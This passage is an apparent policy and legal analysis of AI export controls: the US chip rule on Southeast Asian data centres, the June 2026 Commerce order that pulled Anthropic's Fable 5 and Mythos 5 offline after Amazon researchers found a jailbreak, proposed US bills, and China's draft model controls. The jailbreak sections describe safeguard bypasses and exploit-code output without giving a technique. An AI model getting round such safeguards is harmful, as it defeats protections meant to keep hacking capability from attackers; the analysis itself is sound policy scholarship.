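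Singapore wants access to advanced American technology in return for its help. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to work on continued "trusted access" to that technology. The details will matter to Singaporean cloud companies, which now need a licence where nearby American-owned rivals do not.

Singapore and Malaysia have also complained that Washington has given them too little evidence. According to Teoh, the Singapore authorities said they "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that he had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Johari asked for the shipping documents behind any claim that companies had re-exported chips. These complaints may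 partly be excuses for inaction, but Malaysian customs officers need to know which shipments to trace, and BIS will find it hard to prove that a government tolerates evasion if BIS has not shared its evidence.

In mid-November, Singapore and the United States agreed to stay in contact about the investigations of Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). BIS needs such help because it has few staff in the region, with one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia as of 2025. Even several more officers could not regularly inspect 117 projects in Malaysia. Inspectors who visit a server room can count the chips but cannot see who is using them. They need the operator's customer records to find that out, and Malaysian law does not yet require operators to give those records even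 to the Malaysian government.

### The industry's objections

Many of the industry's complaints concern the cost of finding out who a customer is. A company registered in Singapore may belong to a fund in the Cayman Islands that belongs to a company in Beijing. The operator has to trace that chain and then work out whether the customer is reselling its computing power. Large cloud companies have staff for this work, but a small Malaysian operator may not. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, because sellers already need a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies. Sellers therefore already have to find out who owns a buyer. However, a shipment happens once, while an operator's customers and their workloads can change every day.

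BIS issued an interim final rule, so it took effect before anyone could comment. The usual justification is that advance notice would have allowed companies to rush chips abroad before the rule took effect. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider addressing the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. But the 90-day period expires only a month after comments close, so an operator may have to cut off a customer before it knows whether BIS will change the threshold.

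Investors are worried about money they have already committed. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35 per cent, of the investments Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new projects had stalled. Mustaffa quotes an anonymous former project manager who thinks up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". These figures probably overstate the rule's effect. The bankers spoke on 13 November, before BIS published the rule, and the Megaspeed scandal had already unsettled lenders by then. The former manager also said operators had reserved more electricity than they might need so that they could fix its price, so some of the lost capacity may have existed only in contracts.

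Chip companies have long argued that strict controls push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. This is a reasonable concern over several years, especially for countries put on a list of suspects with little warning. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes, and it can point to the exemptions and to case-by-case review. The exemption for American-owned companies is less reassuring to Malaysia, because it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors that the Malaysian government has spent years encouraging to build. The exemption makes sense for BIS, which can demand records from an American parent company and punish it if it lies.

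The government's best argument for the November rule is that denying a Chinese developer 10,000 chips in Shanghai achieves little if the developer can rent the same chips in Johor and run the same program on them. The government's January policy weakens that argument, because the United States is now willing to consider direct sales of H200s to China. The November rule will have a clearer purpose if BIS refuses most of those sales. If BIS approves many of them, Chinese companies will need Johor less, and Malaysian operators will bear the cost of a rule that achieves little.

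### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Other departments often influence export rules, and officials from Defense, State and Energy normally review licence applications. The president can also direct how Commerce uses its powers under the 2018 statute. The statement does not by itself make the rule unlawful, because Commerce issued the rule and the published text presents it as the department's own. The text also lists BIS officials as contacts for questions.

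BIS has to administer a rule that it says others wrote. When an operator in Johor asks how to count a linked data centre, a BIS official will have to explain what the drafters at the Treasury meant. If the answer is unclear, the official may have to consult the drafters first, which could delay licences as a 90-day deadline approaches. The Treasury is also heavily involved in trade and financial negotiations, so Malaysia and Singapore could reasonably conclude that their place on the list is open to bargaining. The EU's critics have a similar fear about the Commission, which both negotiates trade deals and fines American companies.

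Companies will have trouble getting a court to examine how officials drafted the rule, because the 2018 statute exempts most export-control decisions from the usual American procedures for public comment and court challenges. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. An operator that has only continued an existing service might try the second argument, but it would be suing the agency that decides on its next shipment of chips.

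## The US order cutting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreigners could not use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. The order had treated using a model over a network as an export, but in its November chip rule, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly kept to its old position that using a computer over a network is not an export.

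### From voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would decide which models were good enough at hacking to qualify. Under the order's own terms, this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

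Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, almost eight weeks before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test these safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release.

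Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, and that officials and Anthropic held a series of tense calls. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours", a White House official told Politico.

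The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence to send the models abroad or release them to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

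Access came back in stages. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

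The US lifted the export controls after Anthropic made a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The executive order had invited developers to do some of this voluntarily.

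### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes from the letter and officials' remarks, not from a published technical report. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government needed to strengthen its own defences before the model could return, which might take a few weeks. That reason supports a delay, which is roughly what happened. The letter, according to Freifeld, instead warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

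Anthropic said other models could already do everything the jailbreak had exposed. Its first statement described the findings as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. By the end of June, after studying the report with Amazon and the government, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

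If those results are right, a Chinese intelligence agency blocked from using Fable 5 could still get the ability Amazon had reported by using Kimi. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took useful tools away from defenders.

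Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer the government's concern, because it shows only that one bypass produced routine work. Officials also had to consider whether somebody might find what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a bypass that opens up everything Mythos 5 can do. Nobody had found one for Fable 5, but the company had said that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks in future and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. It relied on several layers of defence, including monitoring that could detect and stop an attack the classifiers had missed. Anthropic argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

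Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests were sound. A scale like this would have given both sides more specific criteria to discuss on 12 June, although the government may not want to use one that AI companies wrote.

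The administration's history with Anthropic makes the motives for the order harder to judge. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The administration's concern about hacking therefore extended beyond Anthropic, even if it treated Anthropic more harshly.

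### What an "is informed" letter does

BIS usually imposes a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also impose one on a single company, immediately and privately, by sending an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has often sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, telling them they need a licence to supply particular customers in China. A public rule often follows. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Nvidia received letters about sales to China as recently as 2025.

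The method makes sense when advance notice would let a buyer stock up before the restriction begins. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, because it covered every foreigner instead of particular buyers or one country. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

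### Is a model something export law can control?

Export law covers physical goods, software and technology. Rozenshtein considers the model weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the export regulations, so Commerce did not have to add the weights to its control list first or revive the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on them.

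The letter, however, imposes its requirement on the "models", and Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint qualifies because an engineer needs it to build the machine. The letter does not identify any item that someone would need Fable 5 to build or use.

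Rozenshtein also raises the possibility of treating some of the model's answers as technology. If Fable 5 explained how to use a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might be information necessary for the tool's use. But this would justify controls only on answers of that kind, and most people use a chatbot for other things. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter does not mention individual answers.

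The weights are therefore the government's best candidate for a controlled item. But ordinary users never receive them, so Commerce also has to show that letting someone use the model amounts to exporting it.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, can count as an export. Suppose Anthropic employs an Indian engineer in San Francisco who is not a permanent resident of the United States. If the company gives her controlled technology, the law deems it to have exported that technology to India, the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. This "deemed export" rule prevents a company from avoiding the controls by showing its designs to a foreign visitor in the United States instead of sending them abroad.

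A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Copying Fable 5's weights to the engineer's workstation would probably count as one. A French student in Boston who asks Fable 5 about her essay receives only text, not the model's weights, design or code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not one.

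For users abroad, the government does not need to rely on the idea of a deemed export, but it has to show that the model left the United States. When someone in Toronto uses a model on an American server, the weights stay on the server. BIS had long advised that such remote use is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions containing this advice were still on the bureau's website in June. The House also voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that it did not think Commerce already had power over remote access.

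| Person | What they receive | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who works with the weights | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export to India |
| French student who uses Fable 5 in Boston | Answers | Only if an answer releases the model's technology |
| Employee of a Canadian bank who uses Fable 5 in Toronto | Answers | Only if remote use counts as sending the model abroad |
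| American who uses Fable 5 in Tokyo | Answers | Only if remote use counts as sending the model abroad; citizenship makes no difference |
| Mexican citizen with a US green card who uses Fable 5 in Texas | Answers | No, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person under this law |

Commerce could correctly reply that an agency may change how it interprets its own regulations, and that a bill passed by one chamber does not settle what existing law means. But BIS had given cloud companies the same advice since 2009, and a private letter to one company is a poor way to tell the others that the advice has changed.

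One of the government's arguments is that access to a model slowly releases its technology through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A foreign company that sends Fable 5 a huge number of questions can use the replies to copy some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this.

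The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the chatbot to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one. The distillation argument also has nothing to do with the jailbreak, because ordinary, harmless answers can help train a rival model too. It would apply equally to every frontier model that foreigners can use.

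### Did Anthropic publish Fable 5?

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was already public. The export regulations generally do not cover published information and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this defence plausible because the exception covers widely disseminated software. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

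The defence has a weakness because Anthropic published a service but kept the weights secret, so users could share answers but not the model. It would work better as a reply to the government's theory. If answering a prompt releases the model's technology, Anthropic had been releasing it to anybody who signed up, which looks much like publishing it. If answering a prompt releases nothing, there was no export to license. Neither argument would cover the weights, and the first would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

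### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Section 744.22 restricts exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with two groups of countries that include Iran and Cuba. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will end up with one of those services.

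The rule can apply even when the first recipient is outside the named countries. A Chinese agency could use an account in Singapore or pay a Canadian to ask its questions. Commerce can therefore argue that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, especially since Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos 5's reported hacking ability gives the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis.

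But it is hard to describe every export to every foreigner as "specific". If the possibility of diversion is enough, BIS could use the rule to require a licence for worldwide sales of almost any useful product, and the list of countries would mean little. Mayer Brown says that a worldwide requirement on this basis is unprecedented. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could identify and vet, so the difficulty of recognising anonymous users does not explain their inclusion.

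A licence was unlikely to restore access, because under section 744.22 BIS reviews applications with a presumption that it will refuse them. That presumption would have applied even to a French hospital that nobody suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Anthropic's customers regained access because Commerce changed the order, first for Mythos 5's trusted partners and then for everyone.

### Do interim controls supply the missing power?

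The 2018 statute requires Commerce to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce may use interim controls, sometimes without first finishing a permanent rule. The statute seems to fit a new AI model better than a regulation about military intelligence does, and it is not limited to a list of countries.

However, according to the text on FindLaw, the statute allows these controls only for technology that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment and involves several departments. The departments must consider how controls would affect development in the United States and whether they would stop the technology from spreading abroad. No such proceeding on Fable 5 or on frontier models in general is publicly known. The government could argue that interim controls would be pointless if it had to consult for months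 before using them, but the text puts the identification first.

Even a properly identified technology is subject only to controls on exports, re-exports and transfers. The provision might overcome the lack of a listed item and the narrow scope of section 744.22, but it does not make a chatbot's answer an export. Remote use is therefore the weakest part of the government's case. An order limited to the weights would have been much easier to defend, but it would have left Fable 5 online and done nothing about the jailbreak.

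Commerce had other options, but they had problems too. It could have published a temporary control on models with certain abilities, which Mayer Brown suggests it might still do. That would have told other developers whether the control applied to them, but it would not have settled the question of remote use. Another option was the emergency-powers law behind the Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services. That law covers transactions as well as exports, but it protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

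### Why no court decided

The exemption that protects the November chip rule from ordinary court review also covered the June letter. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let courts overturn arbitrary or poorly supported decisions. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Congress created the exemption deliberately, having included a similar one in the export law of 1979.

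Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order. The company had built its platform on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) says that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

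American courts generally do not rule on a dispute that has ended, but they make an exception for short-lived government actions that are likely to happen again to the same party. Legion might have tried to use this exception. Instead it dropped the suit (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

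Anthropic did not sue over the order. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and daily talks with officials brought its models back, probably faster than a lawsuit would have. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises other companies to consider the same approach. This is sensible for one company, but if every developer does it, no judge will decide whether the Commerce Department has the power it claimed.

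Anthropic has fought other government measures. In its dispute with the Pentagon, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the supply-chain label and Trump's instruction that federal agencies stop using Claude. Those measures rested on other laws, so the government could not rely on the export statute's exemption. Fortune (2026) reported in late August that a narrower case about the label was still pending in an appeals court.

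### A decision by one department

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments normally review licence applications, so Commerce can require a licence for every foreign user of a product with less outside review than a single application would get.

Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, it is hard to see how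 CAISI's work supported the order, and the government has not published an evaluation that would explain this.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order and requested an answer by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence pointed to use by military intelligence, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. On 3 August five senators sent nine more questions to Lutnick and five other senior officials, with a deadline of 30 days. They asked what notice a company would receive, how it could present technical evidence, and whether it could appeal (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). Kessler's testimony answered part of the first letter, but it is unclear whether Commerce replied to either letter in writing.

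The order also changed what the June executive order means in practice. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that Commerce imposed the mandatory approval system that the executive order had disclaimed. This overstates the legal point, because the executive order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it separately preserves departments' existing powers. But companies can hardly treat the review as optional after Kessler told the House that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers do not follow the executive order's pathway.

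A government can have good reason to act in secret for a few days if a jailbreak exposes dangerous abilities, because explaining the danger in public could help attackers. That does not justify having no published standard for imposing or lifting such an order. The government could publish a standard without revealing any jailbreaks, and other developers would then know which findings could lead it to order their products offline.

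### How other governments reacted

There is no public sign that the US government consulted an allied government or a foreign regulator before it sent the letter. It would have had little time, since officials were still negotiating with Anthropic that day. The restrictions covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the terms that Anthropic described made no exception for it or any other allied body.

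European reactions were mostly about dependence on American technology. Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a country relying on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

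Foreign regulators could do little more than object. The EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot make an American company supply one. If a French or British agency had told Anthropic to restore the service, complying would have been a crime in the United States. The only practical option was to persuade Washington, and the public record does not show whether allied governments influenced the decision to lift the controls.

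Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that losing the models had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. But American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

The five senators think the episode could push customers towards Chinese models, many of which companies can download and run on their own servers. As evidence, they say the share price of a Chinese AI developer on the US export blacklist roughly doubled after the order. A share price reflects investors' expectations and does not show that customers switched. Planning for another shutdown is cheaper than abandoning American models, and Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, has advised companies to prepare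 for AI models becoming unavailable.

Another order could cut off only foreign users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreigners, it will be able to block them and keep serving Americans. The June order also cut off American businesses, which therefore had strong reason to complain to their own government. Foreign customers would lose the protection this gave them if a new order blocked only foreigners.

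### Three bills in Congress

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep stricter laws.

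| Proposal | Backing | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Representative Lori Trahan | Contains no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies; developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

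Any of these would give Commerce a more suitable power than the one it used in June. A regulator that can block a dangerous model does not have to prove that a chatbot's answer is an export, and it can protect people from American hackers as well as foreign ones.

The MONITOR Act would have made the biggest difference to Fable 5. Anthropic would have had to satisfy the regulator before 9 June, when no customers depended on the model yet. But regulators would still need emergency orders, because someone may find a jailbreak only after millions of people have started using a model. Mandatory approval could also delay useful models, including those that help defenders find flaws in their own software.

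Because the FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, developers could still be unable to tell in advance what will get a model blocked, which was their complaint in June. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators who already knew the model might have assessed Amazon's finding in hours. But most of that proposal's measures would take 18 months to begin, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

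All three would also give the new power to Commerce, the department that sent the June letter. How well they prevented a similar decision would depend on who inside Commerce made it, what evidence that official had to show the company, and how quickly a court could review it. Unless Congress also narrowed the existing export powers, Commerce could ignore the new procedure and send another "is informed" letter.

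## China's draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, four months after the American order against Anthropic, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the technology behind the country's largest AI models. Foreigners could still use those models over the internet, but Chinese developers would need a licence to hand over unpublished weights. Developers who published the weights for everyone would get a licence automatically. The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version was publicly known in early December.

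### A draft list and a duty already in force

The ministries want to add 40 entries to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Ministry of Commerce (2026), in its Announcement No. 48, puts 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 prohibited technologies, which companies could not export at all, and 26 restricted ones, which they could export with a licence. The main AI entries are:

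| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", or above thresholds for size or ability |
| AI agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above performance thresholds |
| Hacking | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
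| Hardware | None | Design of some AI chips; fast links between chips in large clusters |

Core data and important data are categories in China's data security law. Core data concerns national security and the foundations of the economy. Important data is a wider category of information that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked.

These prohibitions and licence requirements are still proposals. But since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the draft list. The announcement requires this when:

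- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology;
- the ministry tells a company to register for some other reason.

The company must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. Exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October must also be registered. The announcement does not require companies to wait for approval, so it sets up a way to gather information, not yet a licensing system. The last item on the list resembles the American "is informed" letter, but it only allows the ministry to demand registration.

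On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The ministries consulted on their previous revision of the catalogue in January 2025, and the final notice (2025) took effect the day they published it that July. If the new controls also take effect on publication, companies could face a licence requirement with no transition period.

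### Which models would need a licence

An annex to the announcement contains the thresholds. According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, another name for its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

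Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, meets the second condition. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that it has more than two trillion parameters, and the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) puts the number at 2.8 trillion. Neither gives its training compute. The rule of thumb from the first section allows a rough estimate. If the model used all 2.8 trillion weights for every token, it would reach 10^26 operations after:

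10^26 ÷ (6 × 2.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6 trillion tokens

However, many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed. If Kimi K3 used 5 per cent of its weights, it would reach the compute threshold after training on about 120 trillion tokens. Developers of recent models have reported training on tens of trillions, so Kimi K3 could fall on either side of the threshold, but its size alone would be enough to restrict it.

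The capability condition is harder to apply because Rong does not say who would rank the models. A model could also drop out of the top ten when foreign companies release better ones. Still, the condition would cover models that the other two do not. According to Rong, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size threshold, but ranks in the global top ten.

The conditions on training data apply to models of any size. A small model that a Chinese utility trained on sensitive data about the power grid could be restricted or prohibited, even if it were much less capable than well-known chatbots.

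The draft sets unusually specific tests for agents. One covers technology that lets an agent split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the splitting and 90 per cent success on the steps. Another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together. A company can learn more from these numbers than from a general reference to advanced AI. But an agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks testers choose, so a developer and the ministry could get different results for the same product.

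### What counts as an export

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, report that the ministry therefore excludes from the controls access through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to use another over a network. A German company that uses Kimi K3 through an API, for example, never receives the model's weights. The ministry also excludes websites, apps and software rented online. The American order of June had treated this kind of access as an export.

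Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, because the weights leave China. A Chinese company could get an automatic licence to install one on its own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a user's device. This gives foreign users the weights, but a model small enough for a phone will usually be far less capable than one with two trillion parameters.

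For Moonshot, the rules would work roughly as follows:

| What Moonshot does | Since 16 October | If the draft takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sells API access to a company in Germany | Nothing required | No licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new model above the thresholds | Must register | Automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished model above the thresholds on the German company's servers | Must register | Needs a licence |
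| Sells the technology behind that model to a foreign buyer | Must register | Needs a licence |

A Chinese developer that rents computing power abroad could face both American and Chinese controls. To run an unpublished model of this size on 1,000 H200 chips in the Malaysian data centre described earlier, the developer would need a Chinese licence to send the weights there. It might not get an automatic licence, because it doesn't own the servers. The data centre's owner also needs an American licence to keep supplying the chips.

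China's control would also end sooner than America's. BIS regulates a chip's transfer from one foreign owner to the next, but the Chinese ministry's test covers only the transfer out of China. If the German company passed the weights to a firm in France, that would not be an export from China, although the ministry could try to prevent it through conditions in the original licence.

### Published weights

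Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published model weights that anyone can download. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so foreign users could keep running the published version of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The exclusion is practical because no Chinese agency could recall copies held abroad. Rong says Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than two trillion parameters, would not qualify because Baidu has not released its weights.

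Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, reports that developers could open-source future models under automatic licences, which the ministry describes with a phrase meaning roughly "export as soon as you report". Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, says that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. This suggests that registration was not delaying releases, though the account supports the policy and gives no details of the models.

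Under automatic licensing, the ministry would learn of a release while officials could still stop it, perhaps by moving the technology to the prohibited list. The ministry has not said when, if ever, it would refuse an automatic licence.

The draft also gives companies a reason to publish their model weights. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a closed model on a German customer's servers. If it published the same weights under an automatic licence, they would enter the public domain and the German company could download them. The licensing burden would therefore fall mostly on companies that keep their models closed, which is consistent with the ministry's stated aim of encouraging open source. Even if Moonshot published the weights, its unpublished training methods could still need a licence.

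This outcome is milder than some foreign users had feared. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. It advised businesses that depended on a Chinese open model to have a backup, which is still reasonable because the ministries could later tighten the catalogue and stop the supply of new versions.

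### The commerce ministry and the Cyberspace Administration

The commerce ministry's Bureau of Security and Control issued the announcement together with the science ministry. The legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology. China licenses technology with both civilian and military uses under a separate system. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, compares that system with the catalogue.

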